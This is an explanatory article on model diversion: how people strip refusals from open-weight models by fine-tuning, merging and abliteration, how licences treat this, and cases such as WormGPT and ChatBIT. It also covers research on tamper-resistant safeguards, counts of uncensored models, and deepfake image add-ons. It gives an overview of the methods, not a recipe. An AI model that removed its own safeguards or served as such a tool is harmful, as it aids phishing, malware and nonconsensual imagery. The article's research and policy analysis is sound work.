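# Model diversion: repurposing open and fine-tunable AI models for prohibited uses

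## What counts as model diversion

Model diversion is a form of AI misuse in which someone repurposes a trained model in ways its developer did not intend. Its best-known product is the "uncensored" chatbot, a freely downloadable model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The term "model diversion" comes from *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of misuse tactics by researchers at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org.

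### Weights, refusals and licences

For practical purposes, a language model is its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI with GPT-4, keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever its licence allows them to do afterwards. Meta's Llama family is the standard example. Journalists usually call Llama "open source", but when Meta addresses that question in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it says Llama comes under "a bespoke commercial license".

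The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. Some companies sell this as a service, called hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the data and the company trains the model and keeps the weights on its own servers. People who have the weights can also edit them directly, which is called abliteration when the aim is to remove refusals. A derivative is any model made by changing, merging or compressing an earlier one.

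Safeguards against misuse include input and output filters, monitoring and account bans around the model, and a tendency to refuse that is trained into its weights. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers frequently filter forbidden material out of the training data, and many describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of a model's answers) as a way to make output that breaks their policies less likely. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's surrounding safeguards and can alter its trained tendency to refuse.

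A licence is the legal permission to use and copy a model. A use policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses, and it binds a downloader only if the licence makes it binding. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) incorporates the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* by reference. The licence gives everyone the right to modify the model and make derivatives but requires them to follow the policy, which prohibits malware, fraud, weapons development and military use, among other things. If a user breaches the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) works the same way.

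Whether removing a Llama model's safeguards is itself a breach depends on the version. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first model in early 2023, prohibited users from removing "any security or protection used by Meta". The Llama 2 policy has no such clause, so an uncensored Llama 2 breaches the terms only when someone puts it to a use the policy prohibits. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", so making an uncensored Llama 4 is a breach even before anyone uses it.

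### The definition and its neighbours

Marchal and colleagues reviewed roughly 200 media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted the tactics they found into two groups. In the first, people exploit what a working system can do, for instance by cloning a politician's voice. In the second, they compromise the system itself by attacking either its training data ("data integrity") or the model, its settings and its prompts ("model integrity"). Model diversion is one of the attacks on model integrity.

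The paper's text defines model diversion as repurposing generative models, often open-source ones, away from "their intended functionality or from the use cases envisioned by their developers". Its table gives a shorter definition: "Repurpose pre-trained model to deviate from its intended purpose". Neither definition mentions prohibition or harm.

This follows from how Marchal and colleagues define misuse, which includes both deliberate uses that may cause downstream harm and attacks on AI systems. They classify diversion as an attack, so it counts as misuse even without evidence of harm. Their data include two diversion cases. They coded the goal of one as research, which they class as benevolent, and the goal of the other as subversion, meaning opposition to the powerful, which they class as not inherently adversarial. "Attack" is an odd word for much diversion, because the developer of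 an open-weight model has already handed the model over, and Llama 2's developer also gave written permission to alter it.

Both of the paper's examples of model diversion involve further training. Taken literally, the definition would also cover someone who runs an unmodified model for a purpose its developer never had in mind, but without some change to the model, diversion is no different from ordinary misuse. That change also separates diversion from most related tactics.

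Jailbreaking is the practice most often confused with model diversion. In a jailbreak, the user finds a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, without changing the weights. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can train against the jailbreak, filter it or close the user's account, but it can't do any of this to an altered copy on someone else's computer. Marchal and colleagues blur the distinction a little by describing jailbreaking as bypassing *or removing* restrictions. Prompt injection also leaves the weights unchanged. An attacker plants commands in outside text, exploiting the fact that the model receives that text in the same stream as its operator's instructions.

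Data poisoning does change a model's weights, but the developer makes the change unknowingly, by training on data that an attacker has corrupted, and ends up with a damaged model. Artists have used a tool called Nightshade in this way against companies that scrape their pictures. In diversion, the person who changes the model intends the result. Model extraction means obtaining the parameters or architecture of a proprietary model. A thief might then divert the stolen model, but diverting an open-weight model requires no theft because its weights are already public.

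### Three tests

The phrase "intended purpose" covers three separate questions: whether the use is outside what the developer meant the model for, whether the developer forbids it, and whether it is harmful. In five cases, the first four of them real and much discussed, the answers mostly do not match, though people who write about diversion tend to assume that they do.

| Case | Outside the intended purpose? | Does the developer forbid it? | Is it harmful? |
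|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBERT, a research model for dark-web text | Doubtful | No ban reported | No, it helps analysts find criminal sites |
| FreedomGPT, a public chatbot without refusals | Yes, Meta licensed the underlying model for research | Probably | Depends on the user |
| WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals | Yes | No ban reported | Yes |
| ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot based on Llama | Yes | Yes, though Meta permits US defence work | Disputed |
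| An uncensored copy of a model under the MIT licence | Yes, if the developer trained it to refuse | No | Depends on the user |

DarkBERT, the example Marchal and colleagues give in their text, is a poor one because it was built for security research. They describe it as the open-source model BERT, trained on the dark web (the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software such as Tor). Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) report in *DarkBERT* that they started from RoBERTa, a later model of the BERT type, and continued its training on text crawled from about 6.1 million dark-web pages. One of their tests was to recognise the sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen data. On text with the sensitive details masked, DarkBERT scored 84.1 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms, while RoBERTa without the extra training scored 44.3. To prevent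 abuse, they planned to release only the version whose training text they had cleaned of such details.

DarkBERT classifies pages and fills in missing words, and it does not converse or write phishing emails. Adapting a general model like RoBERTa to a specialised vocabulary is also normal, so it is hard to see what purpose the researchers diverted it from. The example is odder still because the paper's definition cites the "Malla" study by Lin, Cui, Liao and Wang (2024), which is about criminal services that run on language models.

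FreedomGPT, the example in the paper's table, is closer to what most people have in mind. Age of AI, a venture capital firm in Austin, launched it in 2023 as a chatbot that would answer anything. According to the magazine Relevant, the firm's founder, John Arrow, argued that a model that refuses or passes judgement has "a chilling effect" on its users. The firm's press release, *Now There's an AI GPT Chatbot Without Censorship*, presents the product as a defence of free speech and privacy. FreedomGPT was built on Alpaca, which *FreedomGPT* (Basheer, 2023) describes as a fine-tuned version of Meta's smallest LLaMA model.

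If that ancestry is right, the first LLaMA licence applies, because its restrictions extend to derivative works. Meta allowed only non-commercial research under that licence. A venture firm's public chatbot hardly fits that description, so FreedomGPT probably broke the terms. The lack of censorship has little to do with this, because a heavily filtered consumer chatbot built on the same model would have faced the same restriction. How much harm a chatbot that answers everything does depends on the people using it, and can't be determined from its design.

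WormGPT was clearly harmful, though much else about it is unclear. A Portuguese programmer sold it on a cybercrime forum in 2023, for 500 to 5,000 euros a licence, as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". He told Krebs on Security (2023) that about 200 customers had paid. The security firm SlashNext asked it to write an email pressuring an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result remarkably persuasive. After the press took notice, the seller began blocking subjects such as ransomware and financial crime, but he kept telling forum members that the service would write malware that antivirus programs could not detect.

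Marchal and colleagues list WormGPT under "Targeting and Personalisation" because criminals can use it to tailor phishing emails. This classifies the case by the model's output and omits how its maker obtained the model. He said he built it on GPT-J, an open model that anyone can run, as IT Brew's *Cybercriminals are using AI tools to make phishing easier* (2023) notes. Krebs on Security mentions no use policy that he violated. GPT-J also predates the practice of training chatbots to refuse, so he had no refusals to remove. The claim about GPT-J rests on his word, however, and in the same interview he declined to discuss where his models came from. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* warns that some criminal chatbots of that period may have been just a jailbreak prompt wrapped around ChatGPT. If so, their makers diverted no model.

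Developers' prohibitions are clearest for military use, but even a clear prohibition can do little to prevent it. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. The article identifies the base model as Llama 2 but dates its release to February 2023, when the first LLaMA came out. The discrepancy doesn't matter here because the terms of both models rule out military use. A Meta official called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

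In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) judged that ChatBIT appeared to succeed in demonstrations. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its abilities, and noted that its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta research executive dismissed as "a drop in the ocean".

That same month Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) approvingly lists a project in which Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The Chinese researchers had done much the same thing with the same family of models. Meta made an exception to its rule for the American work, as NDTV reported, but kept the rule itself. The Llama 4 policy of 2025 still lists military use among activities that "present a risk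 of death or bodily harm". Governments and others who want to use Llama for a forbidden purpose can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case. What Meta forbids therefore depends on who is asking, and readers will disagree about whether the result is harmful according to which army they support.

The last case is the reverse of the military one. The MIT licence is a software licence that lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware and releases it under this licence, and someone then removes the refusals and publishes the modified copy. The developer plainly wanted the model to refuse, but it also gave everyone permission to change that. No contract forbids the modification, and a use policy published alongside the model would be only a request unless something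 made it binding. Other laws still apply to what people do with the copy.

### Which reading the evidence can bear

Intended purpose is too loose a standard to be very useful. Developers of general-purpose models rarely write down what they intend, and people who release weights generally hope for uses they have not thought of. Applied strictly, the test would count most domain adaptation as diversion, including DarkBERT. Harm is what people ultimately care about, but it happens where the developer cannot see it. Meta states that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a Llama model once someone has downloaded it, and RSIS (2025), a think tank in Singapore, notes that enforcing the ban on military use remains a challenge. A standard based on prohibition at least provides written terms to check, though these differ by version and by customer, and the MIT licence does not ban any uses.

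Outside researchers can examine a model to establish whether someone has changed it and whether it now answers requests that the original refused. This evidence supports a narrow definition, in which diversion is a change to a model that defeats a restriction its developer trained in, or that fits the model to a use its developer has forbidden. ChatBIT and the uncensored copy under the MIT licence meet this definition, and FreedomGPT probably does. WormGPT meets it only if GPT-J's terms prohibited what its seller did. Establishing harm requires separate evidence, such as a victim or a police case, because the number of uncensored models or their downloads does not establish it.

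## Why safeguards weaken when others can change the model

### Where the safeguards sit

The filters, monitoring and account bans that developers use with a hosted model are not part of the weights that people download. Developers can publish a filter with an open-weight model, but anyone can run the model without the filter, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

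The developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. After outside evaluators found OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. Casper and colleagues say the model has more than 3 million downloads a month. Existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

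A downloaded model keeps its trained tendency to refuse, but people can remove that tendency by fine-tuning the model on harmful content or on examples that contain no refusals, by merging it with a model that refuses less, or by using abliteration, which needs no retraining. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of tests for altered models, cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect.

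According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But the need for skill is a weak barrier, because one capable person can alter a model and publish it for everyone else, and thousands of such altered models already exist. Attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

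### Refusal and knowledge

A model that refuses to explain something may or may not be able to explain it. Removing the refusals adds no knowledge, so an uncensored copy is no more capable than the original. If the original is poor at chemistry, the copy will answer every chemistry question but get many of them wrong.

A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) described an early demonstration in which researchers fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's hosted service. The model became more receptive to requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although they had trained it on neither. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed safeguards and exposed behaviour that was already there.

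New training raises the limit of what a model can do only if it also teaches a skill, as the extra training on dark-web text did for DarkBERT. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied both effects at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They acted as an attacker with strong technical staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

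The altered model did substantially better in biology than the released one, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

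For hacking, by contrast, the additional training raised scores by no more than the margin of error. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. In simulated networks, no model tested completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which a little specialised training does not fix.

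The altered gpt-oss model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of OpenAI's own tests and about as well as o3 on a set of outside biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the untuned gpt-oss.

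OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limits because their training data were small and their tools simple. But they did not give rival open-weight models the same treatment, which if anything makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The larger problem is that the results are becoming dated, since they describe a model from mid-2025 and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists o3 for removal on December 11, 2026. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Published safety results for the other models cover the version the developer released rather than the modified version a determined attacker would use.

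### When the provider keeps the weights

Hosted fine-tuning carries some of the same risk, as the Stanford experiment showed, but the provider can still screen the customer's data, test the finished model before anyone uses it, and withdraw access later.

According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI checks each tuned model after training in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for illegal acts and sexual content involving minors, and blocks the model if it fails too many examples in any one category. An organisation that repeatedly violates OpenAI's policies can lose access altogether, according to the company's *Safety checks* page. Microsoft checked both before and after training, according to its Azure documentation as of March 2025. The training job failed if the customer's data contained hateful, violent or otherwise harmful material above a set severity, and Microsoft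 tested the tuned model before the customer could deploy it.

Screening the data is the weaker of these checks. In work described by Stanford HAI, researchers also weakened a model's refusals with data that moderation tools did not flag, and *TamperBench* lists later attacks of this kind. Testing the finished model can catch some of what screening misses, if the test questions happen to expose it. A bad model that passes both checks still runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor its use and shut it off.

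OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, a middle way between open and closed models. On May 7, 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027 no organisation will be able to start a new fine-tuning job, though existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gives no reason in its notice, so there is no basis for calling the change a safety measure.

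Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) was still publishing fine-tuning guides for its Foundry platform in February. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported on its blog that customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Some of OpenAI's former customers may instead turn to open-weight models, which they can tune without a provider seeing their data or testing the result.

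### Attempts to make safeguards last

Since a developer can't stop people from fine-tuning weights they already have, researchers have tried to make the tuning take more computation. They often measure success by how many steps the tuning takes, where a step is one update to the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

In a well-known 2024 attempt, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed training a model against simulated tampering so that its safeguards would survive real tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two groups who found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. The paper's own comparison excludes the method because it was expensive and hard to run reliably. Developers of other defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but according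 to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

Most of these methods try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from acquiring it. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models learned from the full data, and others from data with documents related to dangerous biology removed. The team filtered the documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, added a classifier that restored harmless documents in part of the data. The strictest filter removed 8% to 10% of documents. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

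The filtered models scored about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge. On the harder of two formats for biosecurity questions, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of a harmful topic.

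Filtered models could still answer correctly when the test included a passage containing the answer, a weakness that matters more as models gain search tools. Adding circuit breaking prevented this when attackers only supplied passages, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence in the study. The experiments relied on multiple-choice questions as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the models had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size.

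Filtering training data also does little to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues examined another project's models, which had been trained without toxic and other harmful text, and found them no more consistently resistant to tampering than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply. If they are right, developers can use filtering to limit the knowledge in an uncensored copy, but not to prevent someone from removing the model's refusals.

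Removing only some of the training data on a subject may not limit how capable a model can become in it. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps may offer little protection, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They hope that finding good data will be a bigger obstacle. The collection that supplied their questions and attack text cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody has yet measured how much this would hinder an attacker.

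### What the 2026 experiments add

Newer work has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which eases the worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse it.

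However, the factor of 7,000 describes the gap in the model's knowledge when its developer finishes it, and filling that gap can still take little further training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much it takes, again with medicine. The study filtered out medical documents and also, at regular intervals during the original training, trained the model away from medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model treated this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many tokens, but still only about 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training. The attacks in the study overcame every defence it tested.

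These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different abilities. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical prose, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its model could answer questions. A model probably learns a field's vocabulary and style well before it learns the facts.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested specialised models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even fine-tuning the largest model, with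 3 billion parameters, took between $47 and $79 of computing time. The study also put the cost of one of the fine-tuning runs from *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has the right data and the skill to use it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) judged that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". It noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse attempts to make a finished model unlearn something, and that filtering appeared more robust. Stephen Casper, who shared the lead authorship of *Deep Ignorance*, belonged to the writing group, so the verdict was hardly a hostile one.

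Protecting open-weight models remains an unsolved problem, as Maiwald and colleagues say, and a safeguard that costs less than $100 to undo will not stop a serious attacker who has the data. The best reason to expect improvement is that filtering reduced the abilities of larger models more than those of smaller ones in both medicine and virology. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But gpt-oss-120b is more than twenty times that size, and none of these studies shows that the trend holds at that size.

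## How often it happens and what the altered models are used for

Nobody can count model diversion directly, because people can alter and run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer can't see them. The press has reported very few cases, but searches of model-sharing sites have found thousands of altered models. It is harder to establish how much those models are used and how much harm they do.

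### What press reports miss

Marchal and colleagues found 191 cases of misuse in the media reports they reviewed. A case could involve several tactics, and their breakdown by goal contains 249 counts. The two diversion cases make up 0.8% of those counts, and only one, FreedomGPT, came from outside research. Attacks of all kinds on AI systems accounted for only 30 counts, 28 of which were research demonstrations or tests.

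Press coverage would miss most diversion even if it were common, because reporters can't see someone alter a model and run it at home. If the output surfaces, as a fake nude or a phishing email, it rarely reveals which model produced it, so Marchal and colleagues would have classified the case by its output. Their data include 22 counts of sexual images of adults made without consent and nine of child sexual abuse material, and some of those images may well have come from altered models.

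Marchal and colleagues warn that news outlets favour sensational incidents and that covert misuse goes unreported. The keywords for their manual search included "Llama", "misuse" and "fake", but not "uncensored" or "fine-tuned". Their data end in March 2024, and the supply of altered models has grown a great deal since.

### Counting the models

Three studies have searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. They are *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026). Their totals differ mainly because the studies counted different things.

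| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without working safeguards, including some that never had any, and compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models labelled with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", and compressed copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, published since January 2024 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

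Including compressed copies changes the total most. A compressed copy stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and volunteers publish these copies in bulk. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 for every original, and three accounts had made 52% of them. Lin and colleagues' total includes 8,647 compressed copies. Without them, about 2,950 models remain, much closer to 10a Labs' number of originals, although the two studies cover different periods.

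Lin and colleagues could not install and test the more than 700,000 language models on the site, so they inferred which ones were uncensored. They collected 17,104 candidates and mapped each one's links to the models it came from and the datasets used to train it. They then labelled 2,436 models from their descriptions and trained a neural network to classify the rest. The network can classify a model with no useful description as probably uncensored if, for example, it was made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on toxic data.

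To check the results, Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the models labelled uncensored and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. "Uncensored" models therefore often still refuse some harmful prompts.

Sokhansanj found a wider gap with a different set of 50 prompts. Twenty modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and five unmodified models with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier preprint.) The selection of modified models favoured large and recent ones from each family, so the 20 were not a random sample. Some prompts tested rules specific to China, including those on social stability, so some of what the study counts as unsafe might be ordinary political speech elsewhere.

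The supply has grown quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. A newly released program that automates the removal of refusals came into use that November, and by early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held throughout the later period, people were still making about 155 a month by other means, so automation may not explain all of the growth. The split is uncertain because 21% of the originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them.

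The number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

All these counts depend on how people describe their models. A model whose maker hides its purpose may not appear in any of the searches, and a harmless role-play model can match Sokhansanj's keywords. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its search results and did not check a sample by hand, so the error rate of the sorting is unknown.

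### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, which implies about 179 million in total. Many of these downloads have nothing to do with diversion, so the total is not by itself evidence of enormous demand for models without safeguards.

The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads, or 11% of the implied total. It is a base model, meaning it has not been trained to behave as an assistant, and its developer released it without safeguards, so there were none to remove. Six more of the ten most downloaded models are also original releases, either from Mistral or from EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J. Together the seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total.

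Including models that never had safeguards makes sense in a study of cybercrime, since criminals can use them, as WormGPT's seller said he did. But it makes the total useless for measuring how many people want altered models.

Uncensored models are a small share of open-weight models, but they are not obscure. Sokhansanj's narrower search found 8,608 of them, about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, with data missing for about a tenth of them. At the time, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

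Even an accurate download count would not show how many people use a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's complete download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that outdated software keeps downloading old models automatically, without meaningful use. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day and, for many of their analyses, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. They still call the result a proxy at best. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it.

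SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 machines in 130 countries running open models that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly half were set up to let the model run code or use other software. The count shows that people deploy open models outside the big platforms on a large scale, but not how many of those models had lost their safeguards.

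### What people build with them

The makers' descriptions give a first idea of what uncensored models are for. When Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for keywords, they found that 44% of the models were advertised for uncensored output in general and 30% for sexual role-play. Only about 4% were advertised for offensive cybersecurity, which covers breaking into systems with or without permission, and 2% for hateful or insulting speech.

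Commercial websites show a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues identified models behind 65 of 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services, and 52 of the 65 used at least one open uncensored model. Among those 52, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories, with some offering more than one.

Lin and colleagues class sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, which is too broad because erotic fiction for adults is legal in many countries. But one role-play service with over 14,000 active users reportedly offered prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service has begun to remove them, but some users have disguised similar prompts to get around the rules.

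Many of the websites also break model licences through commercial use, as with FreedomGPT. Of the 98 open uncensored models behind the sites, 25 (25.5%) had terms that prohibited commercial use, and 25 of the 52 sites used at least one of these models.

Evidence from criminal markets is thinner. The 2024 "Malla" study examined 212 real cases of malicious applications built on language models, for purposes such as writing phishing emails, building phishing websites and generating code that exploits software flaws. Some of the services used uncensored models and others used jailbreak prompts, so not all 212 cases count as diversions. Lin and colleagues later collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build them. A listing shows that someone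 is offering a product, but not that it works or that anyone has used it in a crime.

The two studies that looked for applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, differ sharply on how many are malicious. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 1,045 projects. The reviewers found 229 that used uncensored models and judged 14 of those (6%) to be designed for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Most of the others were private assistants with benign purposes, such as processing documents.

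10a Labs found 1,643 applications and labelled 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious, the rest ambiguous and none benign. An AI model did the labelling, again with no human check. The malicious category also seems broad. The collection has only 358 cybersecurity tools, malware generators and sexual role-play or storytelling applications, so even if all of them were labelled malicious, the label must also cover some chatbots or other general tools. The 25% figure is therefore a rough estimate that depends heavily on how the model applied the label "malicious".

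Few of these projects are popular. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of about seven each.

### Legitimate uses

Security testers have to ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a model that refuses to answer is of little help to them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, said police might use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

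Refusals also hinder more ordinary work. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 uncensored models built for professional tasks, including unrestricted coding, security work and medical advice. Questions on these subjects are more likely to trigger refusals, even when the person asking has a good reason. Novelists face a similar problem when writing about violence and sex, and 2,369 uncensored models advertised adult storytelling.

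Document processing makes up 16% of the applications that 10a Labs found, the same share as cybersecurity. Summarising a contract does not normally require a model without refusals, though a lawyer or doctor with confidential files might want one that won't stop halfway when a document mentions a crime. Some developers may have chosen a model for convenience. 10a Labs found that one uncensored family is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular program for running models locally makes it available with a single command.

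None of these studies measured what share of use is legitimate. A tool for testing a network's defences looks much the same whoever runs it, so researchers cannot determine that share by examining the software.

### Evidence of attacks

NPR describes the evidence on how people use altered models as anecdotal. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for destroying a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a program that removes them. Both cases suggest intent, but the evidence for each is an anonymous person's online posts.

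Sokhansanj cites a team that developed ransomware as a demonstration. The team used an uncensored model to produce the first version, then improved it with a more capable model that had safeguards. But neither the three searches of Hugging Face nor the NPR report links an altered language model to a completed attack or an identified victim.

That gap is weak evidence of safety. Companies that host models, such as OpenAI, can search their own records for criminals and publish what they find, but they have no records of an altered model running on a private computer. Investigators would usually need the attacker's own machine or a confession.

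### Sexual images of real people

The link between altered models and harm is much clearer for images. Image models tend to be far smaller than language models, and Sokhansanj notes that people therefore run them at home and remove their safeguards much more often. People can also fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person and share the result as a small add-on file. Artists use the same technique to reproduce a style.

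*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford study of two model-sharing sites, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models for making deepfakes, which it defines as depictions of identifiable people without their consent. After one of the sites banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025).

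A year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen add-ons explicitly intended for making deepfake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. Targets on the site included sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The add-ons violated Hugging Face's policy. They were designed for an image model that people already used mainly for pornography, so their makers had no refusals to remove and only needed to add a person's likeness.

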